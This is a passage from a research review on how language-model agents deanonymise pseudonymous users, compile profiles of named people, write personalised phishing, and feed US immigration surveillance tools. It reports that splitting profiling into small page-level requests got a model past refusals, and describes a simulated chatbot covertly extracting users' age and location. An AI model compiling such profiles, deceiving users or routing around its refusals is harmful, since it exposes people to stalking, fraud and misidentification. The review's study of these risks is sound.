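| 10 or more | 241 | 48.1% |

Overall recall was only 8.5 per cent because nearly half the users had just one film in common between their two sets. But for the most talkative users, opinions about films, in posts that would not look risky individually, were enough to link the accounts almost half the time.

Reddit histories that included posts on all of a user's subjects were easier to match. The researchers split each account's history by date, discarded a year of posts in the middle, and looked for the later part among 10,000 candidates. Their strongest method had a recall of 67 per cent at 90 per cent precision and 38 per cent at 99 per cent precision.

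### What it costs

Lermen and colleagues spent $1 to $4 on each profile they gave to the web-searching agent. Searching for the 338 Hacker News users therefore cost between $338 and $1,352, or $1.50 to $6 for each correct name.

At $1 to $4 per profile, 10,000 profiles would cost $10,000 to $40,000, and a million $1 million to $4 million. The researchers estimate that a human investigator could need hours per profile. If each took three hours at $50 an hour, 10,000 profiles would cost $1.5 million and take one person about 17 years.

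Money was never the main obstacle for a determined stalker with a single target, who can spend a weekend reading old posts. Agents mainly reduce the skill and patience this takes. They make a larger difference to anyone who wants to search a whole forum without knowing in advance which users are interesting. A company could afford to search 10,000 accounts this way, and a government a million.

But most accounts would be harder to identify than those in the test, so each correct name would cost more. Suppose only one account in 100 belongs to someone the agent could find, and it finds two-thirds of those people. Searching 10,000 accounts would then produce 67 correct names at $150 to $600 each. These prices don't include checking the names, which Li did by reading the transcripts and publications.

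### When most targets have no match

In the LinkedIn test, every person had an account in the pool. But if an employer compared its staff with a forum's users, most employees would have no account there. Precision depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of targets who have a match.

Lermen and colleagues express this as a formula. Let π be the share of targets with a match. R is recall, W is the share of those matchable targets for whom the system names the wrong account, and F is the share of targets without a match for whom it names any account at all. Then

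precision = πR / (πR + πW + (1 − π)F)

Suppose R is 45 per cent, W is 0.45 per cent and F is 0.5 per cent. These invented rates give 99 per cent precision when everyone has a match. For 100,000 targets, the results would be as follows.

| Targets with a match | Right names | Wrong names | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (all) | 45,000 | 450 | 99% |
| 10,000 (1 in 10) | 4,500 | 495 | 90% |
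| 1,000 (1 in 100) | 450 | 500 | 47% |
| 100 (1 in 1,000) | 45 | 500 | 8% |

The system is equally good in every row, but in the last row 11 of every 12 names it gives are wrong, because it has far more opportunities to make a wrong match than a right one. Someone who read only "99 per cent precision" would trust those names far too much.

An attacker can respond by accepting only the most confident matches. To test this, the researchers ran their Reddit system on 5,000 users who had a match and 5,000 who did not. They calculate that, at 90 per cent precision, it would find at least 9 per cent of users with a match even if only one target in 10,000 had one.

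That calculation goes well beyond what a test on 5,000 users can support. In a search for a million people, 100 would have a match and the system would find nine of them. To keep precision at 90 per cent, it could name only one wrong account for the other 999,900 people. Even if it made no mistakes on 5,000 unmatched users, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as three in 5,000. At that rate, it would name 600 wrong accounts along with the nine right ones, a precision of 1.5 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, but the experiment was too small to establish that, and Lermen and colleagues note that their estimates vary a lot when matches are this rare.

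### Whether pseudonyms still protect people

The experiments by Lermen and colleagues support the claim that people who post a lot of personal detail under a pseudonym can no longer assume that identifying them would take too much effort. Their conclusion that "pseudonymity does not provide meaningful protection online" is broader than the experiments support.

The main reason for caution is the choice of subjects, none of whom had constructed a pseudonym to withstand an attacker. People who link their forum account to their CV have little reason to hide their employer or city in their posts, and removing the link afterwards does not change how they wrote. The researchers acknowledge that these profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. A security blogger makes the same objection more sharply in flyingpenguin's *AI Security Researchers Getting Better at Crying Wolf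 About Privacy*, arguing that whistleblowers and others who really need a pseudonym already construct it with an attacker in mind.

The split accounts have a similar weakness, because both parts come from one person who used one username and was equally open about the same interests in each. Someone who opens a second account to discuss an illness or an abusive partner may deliberately avoid everything they mention on the first.

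The researchers argue that such biases inflate recall but should not affect how often the system guesses wrong. Even if that is right, precision would still fall in a population where fewer people have a match.

Their figures for very large pools are projections. The line fitted to six LinkedIn measurements predicts 45 per cent recall among a million candidates and 27 per cent among 100 million, which is more than 1,000 times the largest pool they tested (89,000). The blog Flyingpenguin, which mistakenly counts four measurements, points out that a much larger pool would contain many more near-identical people, and the reasoning stage might then fail faster than the line predicts.

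Flyingpenguin also objects that the models may have seen the Hacker News posts during training, so some of the apparent reasoning could be memory. Lermen and colleagues cannot rule this out, but they note that giving a model more time to reason improved the results, which memory alone would not explain. How a model found the name makes little difference to the person behind the account, though, and newer models can often name an author from memory alone.

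### Naming an author without searching

In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, the journalist Kelsey Piper describes giving Claude Opus 4.7 an unpublished 125-word passage she had written. In this test, from spring 2026, Claude named her as the most likely author, while ChatGPT and Gemini each guessed a different writer. Semafor's *AI tools are making online anonymity increasingly difficult* (2026) reports that its writer Tom Chivers got the same result with part of his 2019 book. His test is weaker because the book could have been in the model's training data. Claude failed to identify people who had published nothing under their own names.

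In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) reported a test from November in which they gave models a single text, with no web access or list of candidates, and asked who had written it. Their most important material was 15,136 reviews of papers submitted to ICML, a machine-learning conference, in 2020. The conference had never published the reviews or the reviewers' names, so no model could have memorised the answers. Only one of the researchers, a former chair of the conference, handled the reviews.

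Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55 per cent of them. This partly answers the objection about careless subjects, because these reviewers had been promised anonymity. But they were researchers who regularly publish in the same field under their own names, and most people leave much less for a model to learn from.

On Reddit, Fable 5.2 gave the correct username for 31 per cent of recent comments overall. It was right 69 per cent of the time for users with more than 500 posts in the same community over the previous year, and 2 per cent of the time for those with none. Its accuracy was 79 per cent in a community for C++ programmers and 13 per cent in one for questions about anthropology. An attacker would often still have to find the person behind the username.

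A model that identifies an author might only be guessing who works on the subject. To check this, Desai and colleagues took 34 new research papers and gave Claude Opus 5.5 only five keywords about each. They told it to suggest two researchers in the field, and one of them was an author in 12 per cent of cases. With the title and abstract, the figure was 53 per cent. When the model read the full text, it named the author for 76 per cent of the papers. Knowledge of the subject therefore explains a good part of the result, and the rest of the text adds to it.

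Fable 5.2 rarely declined to name someone, so many of its answers were wrong, but its stated confidence helped show which ones were right. On the public texts, it gave a confidence of at least 25 per cent for a quarter of its answers, and 87 per cent of those were correct. That is about 218 right names and 32 wrong ones for every 1,000 texts. A company that relied only on these answers to identify who wrote a critical review would still accuse the wrong person about one time in eight.

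People who write little in public remain hard to identify in this way. Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer for none of the ICML reviews by people it rated as completely unfamiliar, compared with 76 per cent of those by people it rated as most familiar. This protection may not last, because anyone who keeps a copy of a text can try again with a later model. Claude Opus 5.5, released less than two months before Fable 5.2, had identified who wrote only 17 per cent of the Reddit comments. The ICML reviews were written in 2020, when no model could do this, and six years later a model could identify who wrote more than half of them.

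## Consented trials: profiling and deceiving named people

Unlike re-identification, which works from a text to a name, profiling starts with a name or a face and looks for more about the person, such as where they live, whom they know and what might persuade them to open an email. Researchers can't ethically do this to strangers, so most of the evidence comes from people who agreed to take part. These participants can also say which of the collected facts are true.

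### Stated, inferred and combined facts

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Profiling for Pennies*, sort what a stranger can learn about someone into three levels.

- *Stated facts* appear in plain words on some page, such as an email address on a university website. An ordinary search engine can find them.
- *Inferred facts* follow from a single source that doesn't state them. A post about watching a certain television series after school gives away the writer's approximate age.
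- *Combined facts* emerge only from several sources together. This is the mosaic effect, in which facts that are harmless one by one reveal something sensitive when combined.

One volunteer in the study had a public account about hobbies. No single post was sensitive, but many came from cafés near a workplace in one city, the weekend posts came from another city, and some showed expensive restaurants in both cities. An agent used these posts to infer the volunteer's weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough level of wealth. The volunteer confirmed all of it and was shocked.

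In a separate survey, 60 people rated combining facts as a more serious invasion of privacy than inferring them, but they disagreed widely about whether a stranger who investigates public information invades privacy at all.

### Inferring age, place and income from posts

In *Beyond Memorization* (2023), the main early study of inferring personal facts from text, Staab, Vero and colleagues gave nine language models the comments of 520 Reddit users and asked for eight attributes of each user, including age, location and income. In an example modelled on the real comments, a user complains about being stuck at a junction waiting for a "hook turn". GPT-4 inferred that the user was in Melbourne, where drivers make this unusual manoeuvre.

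GPT-4's first guess was right for 85.5 per cent of the attributes tested. It did best on sex (98 per cent) and place of birth (93 per cent), and worst on income (63 per cent). Its accuracy was 86 per cent on location and 78 per cent on age.

The researchers labelled the profiles by reading them, with help from search engines and the names of the forums. The users never confirmed the labels, so the score measures how often GPT-4 agreed with a careful human reader. The test also used only the attributes that a reader could work out with reasonable certainty. These made up 1,066 of a possible 4,160 (eight for each of 520 users), or about two per user. The test therefore doesn't show how often GPT-4 would have invented an income for someone who had given no hint of one.

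The labour saving is clearer. The researchers spent about 112 hours on labelling, and they estimate that the models did the same work 240 times faster at a hundredth of the cost.

Staab and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that makes friendly conversation while trying to learn the user's age, sex and home town. GPT-4 played both the chatbot and the users, who had instructions not to reveal these facts. The chatbot still got 59 per cent of them right. For ethical reasons, the researchers did not test real people, who might be more or less careful than the simulated users.

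Accuracy rose with model size, from 51 per cent for the smallest version of Llama 2 to 66 per cent for the largest, and current models are far stronger than any in that test. By November 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 could often name the author of a text outright. But not all newer models have been reliable at inference. In the main trial by Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 98 per cent of their agent's statements about personality, values and beliefs were correct when it ran on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 21 per cent were correct when it ran on GPT-4.1, a model of about the same age.

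### The trial on 30 researchers

For that trial, the team recruited 30 people who had been first authors at a computer science conference. The team gave the agent, IcebergExplorer, each person's name and main affiliation. It searched the web, discarded pages that seemed to be about someone else, and kept a list of facts that it extended and corrected over several rounds. Human checkers then verified every fact. For comparison, three doctoral students did the same task by hand.

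The last row of the table comes from a second trial, on 30 volunteers with various occupations.

| Who searched | Facts per person | Correct | Time per person | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 93% | 21 minutes | 3% |
| Agent with GPT-4o | 70 | 92% | 5 minutes | 30% |
| Agent with GPT-4.1 | 101 | 79% | 14 minutes | 3% |
| Doctoral students | 15 | 100% | 18 minutes | – |
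| Agent with GPT-4.1, second trial | 68 | 92% | 6 minutes | 0% |

The paper's headline claim is over 90 per cent accuracy within 10 minutes for under $3, but these figures come from different models. The price is for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which took 21 minutes. GPT-4o was fast and accurate but refused almost a third of the cases. The second trial fits the claim best, although the paper gives no price for it.

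"Accuracy" here means precision, the share of reported facts that were correct. Recall is unknown because nobody had a complete list of what was public about each person. Even at 93 per cent accuracy, a profile of 96 facts contains about seven false ones, and nothing marks them as false.

The second trial is stronger evidence in one respect, because the volunteers checked the facts about themselves. In the first, outsiders checked the facts and could have accepted a false statement from a web page. Three-quarters of the volunteers in the second trial discovered information that someone had published without their consent, and all of them said they had no control over what the agent had found.

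### Refusals depend on the product

Companies train their assistants to refuse some requests for personal information, but in the trial refusals varied widely with how the model was used. When Chen, Zhang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for a profile without giving it web access, it refused 70 per cent of the time, but with web search it never refused. Its "deep research" mode, which browses for longer and writes a report, refused every time. Inside IcebergExplorer, the same model refused 3 per cent of the time, probably because each of the agent's requests covered only a page or a few facts and did not look like profiling.

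Assistants that complied were often too inaccurate to be useful. Gemini with search and extra reasoning produced 17 claims per person, with less than 4 per cent correct, and Meta AI produced 18, with less than 1 per cent correct. GPT-4o was the exception, with nine claims and 92 per cent accuracy. In 2025, most of these products were more likely to harm a person by producing a false profile than an accurate one.

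In February 2026, Lin, Pi and colleagues reported in *Consent-Based LLM-OSINT for Person Profile Compilation* that Claude and ChatGPT's research mode often refused to compile a profile, while a system the researchers had built from openly available Qwen models completed the task. As with geolocation, tests of products that refuse can therefore understate what AI agents are able to do.

### Whether the agents beat human analysts

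IcebergExplorer found about six times as many facts as the doctoral students, and its developers conclude that it surpasses human experts. Lin and colleagues got the opposite result when they tested their system on ten people who had consented, giving it only each person's name.

| | Automated system | Human analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Claims that were correct | 81% | 95% |
| Known facts that were found | 73% | 93% |
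| Profile fields with contradictions | 18% | 0% |
| Time per person | 1.5 hours | 4.2 hours |

The results probably differ mainly because the humans spent different amounts of time. The students stopped after an average of 18 minutes, while the analyst in the second study continued until the profile seemed complete. The counting method may also have contributed, since Chen, Zhang and colleagues split their results into the smallest facts that could be checked. The systems also used different models. Together, the studies suggest that an agent finds more than a person who works quickly but less than one who takes as long as needed.

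Many of the automated system's mistakes came from combining sources. One profile contained traces of several universities in the United States and Europe that the system had not reconciled. Without the step that merges duplicate entries and settles conflicts in the knowledge graph, contradictions appeared in 42 per cent of fields instead of 18 per cent. The mosaic effect can therefore mislead, because combining true facts about two different people gives a false picture of both.

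Ten people are too few for precise figures, and the paper is inconsistent about who they were. It describes all ten as members of the research team, but it has only four authors and elsewhere refers to volunteers. If some participants helped build the system, they may have been easier to find than most people.

### How far academics represent other people

Academics are easy to profile because universities publish their photographs and career histories, journals list their co-authors, and many of them have personal websites. Chen, Zhang and colleagues chose them for this reason and describe the results as a likely upper bound on exposure. The volunteers in the second trial had more varied backgrounds, and with the same model the agent found about a third fewer facts about them, though still 68 per person. The researchers do not break this group down by occupation or report how much its results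 varied. They also say that half of their main participants were scholars.

Requiring consent also makes the samples less representative. Lin and colleagues had trouble finding participants because people worried about what would happen to their data. Someone hiding from a former partner is unlikely to volunteer for a test of how easily a machine can find them, so the trials provide little evidence about the people who could be harmed most.

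A much larger study gives a better idea of how exposure varies. For an experiment on deceptive emails, Czybik, Kouam and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models*, searched the web for the email addresses of all 7,741 employees of a German university. They found public information linked to 4,010 of the addresses (52 per cent). Searching by name would have found more, but even at a university, this simple method found nothing usable for almost half of the staff.

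For people with little information about them online, being mistaken for someone else may be a greater danger than being exposed. A system searching for a nurse with a common name may find someone with the same name and a larger online record, then attribute that person's history to her. The trials on academics hardly test this risk, because a name and a university together usually identify one person.

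### From a face to a name

An investigator can also start from a photograph of a stranger. A face search engine compares a face with pictures on public web pages and returns the closest matches. PimEyes, one of the best known, is open to anyone who pays. It returns pages rather than names, so until recently a person had to read the pages to identify the stranger.

In autumn 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, published a video of a system they called I-XRAY. It used Meta's Ray-Ban smart glasses as the camera, PimEyes to search for faces, and a language model to read the results. In the video, the students learn the names of classmates and strangers within moments of seeing them, and in some cases their home addresses and relatives' names. They approach one stranger as if they had met her before. The students did not release the program. Chen, Zhang and colleagues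 cite press coverage of such modified glasses as a sign of how AI has changed the risks to privacy.

I-XRAY was a demonstration, not a consented trial. It showed that two students could connect products already on sale to identify at least some passers-by, but it did not measure how often this works. A video with five successes looks the same whether the system failed on five other people or on 500. The video also can't show how often I-XRAY would give a wrong name, which could happen whenever the person has no pictures online but someone who looks similar does. A proper test would need a large group of consenting people, including some with no public photographs, and would count wrong names separately from failures to return a name.

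The trials of profiling agents are only roughly comparable, because the agents started with a person's name and looked for photographs of them. When IcebergExplorer used Gemini 2.5 Pro, 83 per cent of the photographs it returned showed the right researcher. With GPT-4.1, 60 per cent showed the right volunteer.

The students had to build the connection themselves, but it may become an ordinary product feature. In February 2026 the New York Times reported that Meta was planning to add face recognition, known internally as "Name Tag", to its smart glasses. Meta was reportedly considering whether to limit the feature to the wearer's contacts or to include people with public accounts on its services. Such a limit would apply to Meta's own software but not to systems like I-XRAY, which used the glasses only as a camera and could have used any other small camera.

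### Personalised phishing

A profile can help someone deceive the person it describes. In the second IcebergExplorer trial, the volunteers made blind comparisons of job offers, product suggestions and headlines. In 87 to 90 per cent of cases, they chose the ones based on the agent's profile of them over the ones made without any knowledge of them.

Phishing messages try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password, and spear phishing tailors the message to its recipient. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested spear phishing on 101 people, most of them recruited around universities. The participants had agreed to receive "targeted marketing emails" and learned the real purpose afterwards. The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups of about 25 and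 recorded who clicked a harmless link.

- An ordinary spam message, slightly adapted, got 12 per cent of its recipients to click.
- An email by human experts got 54 per cent.
- Emails that AI researched and wrote without help got 54 per cent.
- AI emails that a person could correct before sending got 56 per cent.

The agent's profiles were accurate and useful in 88 per cent of cases. In another 8 per cent it found the right person but little useful information, and in 4 per cent it described the wrong person. The participants had made profiling easier by giving their affiliation and field when they signed up.

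The study can't establish that AI matches human experts at spear phishing, though it is often quoted as showing this. With 25 people in a group, a rate of 54 per cent has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. The trial also compared AI emails written for each person with one good email that the experts wrote for their whole group, an invitation to join interdisciplinary research. It does show convincingly that the AI emails worked far better than the spam. They cost about four cents each, while doing the same research and writing by hand took the researchers 34 minutes per target.

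The study's 2026 journal version, *Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing*, reports the same click rates. The emails date from 2024, and current models would probably write better ones.

In a smaller test, about 11 per cent of 108 senior citizens who had volunteered clicked on phishing emails written by chatbots, according to Reuters' *We set out to craft a phishing scam*. The test used nine different emails across the whole group, so it was closer to ordinary phishing than to individual targeting.

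### A larger trial with lower click rates

Czybik and colleagues ran their experiment as part of the German university's compulsory training against phishing. The staff had not consented individually and could not withdraw, but the university's administration and staff council had approved the training, and everyone was warned that it was about to start.

| Type of email | Share who clicked |
|---|---|
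| Generic, written by a person | 4.1% |
| Generic, written by AI | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% |

In this trial, people clicked on the human expert's emails at more than twice the rate of the AI's. The expert, a researcher experienced in phishing, spent seven minutes on each of 100 targets, and 24 of the 99 people who received the emails clicked. The AI emails went to 3,310 people at about three cents each, and 330 clicked. An attacker who needs only one careless employee might still prefer the AI, because it produced far more clicks for much less work.

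The lower rates do not mean that AI had become less persuasive since 2024, because these staff had received training and a warning, while the participants in the earlier trial were expecting marketing emails. Czybik and colleagues also used small models that they could run on their own computers, and found that ChatGPT produced better profiles.

The conclusion that personalisation nearly tripled the click rate is probably too strong. All the personalised emails went to people with public information about them, but most of the generic ones went to people without any, who clicked less often. Among people with public information who received a generic email, an average of about 6 per cent clicked, with group rates from 3.3 to 7.6 per cent. Compared with that average, personalisation less than doubled the click rate. These comparison groups had only about 100 people each, so the size of the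 effect remains uncertain.

More information did not make the emails more effective. Among the third of targets with the longest profiles, 6.3 per cent clicked on a personalised email, compared with more than 12 per cent of the others. Personalisation made almost no difference for people with the longest profiles, since the generic emails had click rates of 5.3 and 5.6 per cent. The researchers found that the models used fewer specific details and more general themes when profiles were long, which a better model might avoid. People with a large public presence may also be more used to unexpected emails from strangers.

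In both experiments, the researchers counted clicks but did not measure how many people would have gone on to enter a password or send money. Testing those later steps raises ethical problems, and some researchers don't even test whether people click. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), a study of emails built from social media posts, asked volunteers to rate how suspicious such emails looked instead of sending them to their targets.

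## Government records: how states use these tools

States also search for information about people, but they rarely ask for consent, and outsiders can't check the findings with those people. Most of the evidence so far comes from paperwork. An agency may first publish a request for information, which asks companies what they could supply. It then issues a work statement listing what the contractor must do, and awards a contract. These documents show what officials wanted and what they paid for. Testimony, leaked manuals and agencies' published lists of their AI systems are better evidence of what officers use.

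US immigration enforcement is unusually well documented. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, and Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which screens travellers. Only some of these agencies' systems are known to use a language model.

| System | Stage reached | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of posts about ICE (Amivero) | Contract since September 2025 | Not in the reported requirements |
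| Zignal Labs, which scans social media | Purchase reported in October 2025 | Unclear |
| NexisXplore, which searches public posts for CBP | In use since January 2025 | DHS lists it as language processing, not generative AI |
| ELITE, which maps possible addresses | In use since June 2025 | Yes, to extract addresses |
| ICE tip line | In use | Yes, to summarise and sort tips |
| Mobile Fortify, which matches faces and fingerprints | In use since May 2025 | No |
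| Monitoring of a million people (Thomson Reuters) | Contract since September 2026 | Unclear |
| Pen-Link's records platform | Planned in October 2026 | Almost certainly, as an assistant for investigators |

### Daily logs of criticism

By February 2025, ICE was looking for a company to monitor the internet for threats. It cited a rise in threats against its agents and leaders, according to contract documents that The Intercept reviewed. ICE also wanted to track criticism, and Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Set Up A Social Media Dragnet* (2025) quotes a requirement for regular updates on the "total number of negative references to ICE found in social media".

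A work statement that ICE finished in May 2025 called for real-time monitoring of "all social media activities" on nine platforms, including Facebook, X, Reddit and Pinterest, according to YAC News' *ICE sought real-time social media watch and daily logs of criticism* (2026). The contractor had to flag negative references to ICE every day, rate posts about the agency as positive, neutral or negative, and track users' emotions, topics and posting frequency over periods of up to several months. The Christian Science Monitor and the Investigations Lab at UC Berkeley's Human Rights Center reported on the document on 1 December 2026.

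Beyond reading posts, the contractor's powers include face recognition, working out users' locations, searching for deleted posts and writing psychological profiles, according to *UC Berkeley Investigation Finds ICE Plans to Monitor Social Media Users* (Maxwell, 2026). Contractors must deliver their reports even when they have no activity to report.

In September 2025, ICE awarded Amivero, a small company in Virginia, a three-year contract worth up to $8.19 million. Contract data list an average of 15 full-time staff. They work for ICE's Office of Professional Responsibility, which normally investigates misconduct by the agency's own employees. YAC News cites a Wall Street Journal investigation that found the office's contractors prepare daily reports and dossiers on people they flag. The contractors include each person's date of birth, workplace, Social Security number, vehicle registration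 and criminal history when they can find them.

Fifteen people can't read everything posted on nine platforms, so software must select most of what they see. But none of the reported requirements calls for a language model, and the commercial packages that Williams and Blum surveyed in 2018 already scored posts as positive or negative. The contract is good evidence that ICE compiles profiles from public posts, but not that it uses AI agents to do so.

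ICE's stated purpose is to identify threats that could disrupt its lawful work, according to documents quoted in *ICE Deploying Tech to Monitor Social Media Constantly* (Wilkins, 2026). Sentiment is a poor guide to such threats. "The raid on our street was cruel" is negative but harmless, while "see you at your house tonight" could be a threat but contains no negative word. YAC News reports that, according to ICE's privacy assessment, the searches start from keywords associated with threats. Starting from keywords would narrow the collection, but it does not explain why ICE also needs a daily log of criticism.

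DHS denies that it conducts mass surveillance or tries to suppress free speech. It says it uses technology to investigate crime while respecting civil liberties, and that its officers face coordinated campaigns of violence. It cites an 8,000 per cent increase in death threats since Donald Trump returned to office, but withheld the yearly number when reporters asked, so the rise could be from 1 threat to 81 or from 100 to 8,100. Lauren Regan, a lawyer who has represented several people investigated for their posts, said the cases she had seen involved rude remarks and nothing close to a true threat. Her clients may not be typical of the people ICE investigates.

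In June 2026, two ICE agents approached Paigelynn Gonyea, a content creator in New York, while she was working at a polling site. According to Maxwell, they gave her a written warning about a post that named the agent who had fatally shot Renee Good in Minneapolis, and asked her to delete the post. Gonyea refused. DHS later alleged that she had posted the agent's home address, which she denies. Prosecutors have reportedly not charged her, and she has filed a records request for the evidence.

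### Software that scans billions of posts

ICE has also bought software licences for Homeland Security Investigations, its criminal investigations branch. Neowin's *ICE now using AI software* describes a five-year, $5.7 million contract for Zignal Labs, a product that scans eight billion social media posts a day and sends selected ones to law enforcement. Schwenk (2025), in *ICE Just Spent Millions on a Social Media Surveillance AI Program*, adds that the Israeli military and the Pentagon also use it.

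The eight billion posts are what the product can process, not how many ICE investigators have looked at. "AI" is also a loose description, because DHS first bought Zignal licences in 2019, for the Secret Service, before language models could do this kind of work from plain instructions. The company may have added a language model since.

ICE has continued to buy such tools. Kimery (2026), in *ICE contract reveals AI social media monitoring capabilities, raises surveillance questions*, reports a contract with Hootsuite that covers AI monitoring, image recognition and the analysis of old posts. ICE has also asked companies about "watch floors", rooms where staff would monitor social media around the clock. Kiowa County Press' *How ICE's plan to monitor social media 24/7 threatens privacy* treats this request as likely to lead to a contract, but the request alone is evidence only of ICE's interest.

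### Screening travellers and visa holders

CBP's screening tool, NexisXplore, helps officers decide which travellers to examine more closely. According to *Open Source and Social Media Analysis*, an entry in DHS's inventory of AI uses, the software translates text, recognises objects in pictures and suggests possible matches for an officer to review. It can also find phone numbers and email addresses that CBP did not have. Officers then check these against government databases for further damaging information.

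DHS classifies the tool as high-impact, a category that requires extra safeguards. It began using the tool in January 2025, but its 2025 inventory still listed testing, the impact assessment and operator training as in progress. In the same entry, DHS states that the tool involves no personally identifiable information, which is hard to reconcile with a search for people's phone numbers. DHS's main safeguard is that an officer reviews every result and never relies on the tool alone.

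The US State Department screens people who are already in the country. In early 2025 it reportedly began "Catch and Revoke", a programme that used AI to review the social media accounts of student visa holders. *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026 by the British campaign group Privacy International, cites a Reuters report that the aim was to revoke the visas of students whom officials perceived as Hamas supporters.

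This is harder than finding a phone number, because a student may quote a slogan to condemn it and a keyword search could mistake that for support. A language model would probably make this mistake less often, but the report does not establish which kind of AI the department used or how often officials overruled it.

### ELITE and the map of addresses

ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement) is a Palantir product that helps ICE officers find people to deport. DHS's *Enhanced Lead Identification and Targeting* describes a modest role for language models in ELITE. Commercial models extract addresses from criminal records and warrants, where they appear in inconsistent and hard-to-read forms. Officers review the resulting leads and decide which to pursue.

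Journalists have described a much broader tool. According to *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026), the news site 404 Media obtained internal ICE material showing that ELITE can map potential targets and generate a dossier on each. ELITE also gives each person's current address a confidence score, and it draws its data from government databases, private brokers and the open internet.

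An ICE official testified in an Oregon case that officers using the map would go to a denser area rather than to a single house where the target had perhaps a 10 per cent chance of living (quoted in Skinner, 2026, *Repression as a service*). Skinner also quotes a warning from Palantir that the software is not meant for ranking places by how many people ICE might detain there.

Both accounts could be accurate, because DHS describes the language model's task while the official described the map. But the difference affects how much oversight ELITE gets. DHS decided that ELITE is not high-impact, saying that it outputs only addresses in a standard format and that this output is not the principal basis for significant decisions. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) found 46 active DHS systems in the same position. The rules presume that such systems are high-impact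 until officials decide otherwise. DHS's reasoning is hard to accept if officers choose a neighbourhood from the map, even if they check each address before knocking.

Suppose ELITE shows 40 addresses in one district, each with a score of 50 per cent, and officers visit them all. If the scores are accurate, officers would find the person they want at about 20 addresses and only other people at the rest. If the scores are too high, more of the homes would be the wrong ones. Engelberg-Nolan and colleagues note that there is no public information on ELITE's accuracy, exact data sources or human-review safeguards.

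Officers almost certainly use ELITE. Five ICE officials told Loftus (*ICE Gave New Hires Access to Restricted Info on Palantir App*, 2026) that the app comes standard on every deportation officer's phone. One officer said that new recruits could open it before their background checks were complete. Loftus also reports that the government never published a legally required privacy assessment of the app. Neither DHS nor Palantir replied to his questions.

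A second Palantir product handles tips from the public. According to DHS's *AI-Enhanced ICE Tip Processing*, a language model adds a short summary to each online tip, which analysts see before they read the details. DHS rates this use as not high-impact. But a tip may come from a neighbour with a grudge, and a summary can leave out the odd wording that would have made an analyst suspicious.

### The planned Pen-Link system

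In October 2026, ICE announced plans to buy a single platform for its investigators' records, with an AI assistant that takes questions in plain English. Wriston and Barragán (2026) report in *Homeland Security eyes no-bid deal for AI-assisted search* that the assistant would have to summarise, map and chart the data, and translate and transcribe recordings. The platform would have to hold billions of communication records and support at least 500 investigators at once.

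The platform's data would include live wiretaps, call records, email and the contents of seized phones, much of which investigators get through legal orders. Most of the data would not be open-source intelligence, but the plan is relevant here because the same platform would also hold social media records and might be able to draw on bought data. The chosen supplier, Pen-Link, already sells ICE a tool called Webloc, which tracks phones with location data from apps and advertising. It is unclear from the notice whether Webloc would supply data to the new platform.

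If it did, an investigator could combine a person's posts, calls and movements by asking one question, and would no longer need to know which database to search or how. Similarly, the agents in the Netflix experiment removed the need for the expertise that the original attack required. The "tower dumps" on ICE's list make this more serious, because they record every phone that connected to a mast during some period, including those of people nobody suspects.

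As safeguards, ICE requires the system to log every use of the assistant and bars anyone from using its data or investigators' questions to train outside models. ICE says that only Pen-Link can reasonably do the work, but it gave other companies until 26 October to respond. The October notice was evidence of a plan, with no stated price and nothing yet in use.

### British agencies and the case for OSINT

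Intelligence agencies publish far less about these tools than immigration authorities do. Privacy International concludes that British agencies appear to use AI to gather and analyse large amounts of public and private data. It says the tools can probably assess sentiment, map relationships, predict movements and identify targets. It had to infer much of this from leaked documents, procurement notices and official statements, so its findings are weaker evidence than a contract for a named product or an officer's testimony about using it.

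In July 2025 the British government allocated another £330 million over four years to a fund that invests in technology for national security. The fund covers technology with both civilian and military uses, and only some of it may be AI. Privacy International found that British rules on AI exempt the intelligence agencies from many requirements. US immigration agencies publish an inventory of their AI systems, though an incomplete one, whereas the British agencies work almost entirely in secret.

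The agencies justify these tools mainly by the volume of material involved. In 2024 the heads of the CIA and MI6, the US and British foreign intelligence services, said that they were using AI to summarise material, generate ideas and find important information in very large collections. ODNI's 2024 strategy made a similar case, and DHS expects ELITE and the tip line to save staff time. The argument is plausible, since in the test based on the work of Microsoft's analysts, GPT-4o could have spared the analysts from reading 44 per cent of the articles.

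Governments seldom publish figures on how well these tools work. DHS does not say how much time it expects ELITE or the tip line to save. The Brennan Center's *Social Media Monitoring* found that DHS officials often describe their use of social media to Congress but rarely discuss whether it works. The department has a good reason to keep some details secret, since people who know which words trigger an alert can avoid them, but publishing the share of alerts that turn out to be right would reveal much less.

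### One million accounts and 100 real threats

As in the search for forum accounts, that share can be very low even when the software is good. Suppose a system screens 1,000,000 accounts, 100 of which belong to people who pose a real threat. It detects 90 per cent of the real threats and raises a false alarm for 1 per cent of the harmless accounts.

- Real threats flagged: 100 × 0.90 = 90
- Harmless accounts flagged: 999,900 × 0.01 ≈ 10,000
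- Precision: 90 / (90 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9 per cent

About 111 of every 112 flags would point to a harmless person, and the system would still miss ten of the threats. For half the flags to be right, the false alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000.

Human review would help, but not enough. At ten minutes per flag, a team of 15 would need almost three working weeks to check them all. If the reviewers correctly dismissed 95 per cent of the false alarms and kept 90 per cent of the real threats, the final list would contain 81 real threats and about 500 harmless people, so 86 per cent of those listed would still be harmless.

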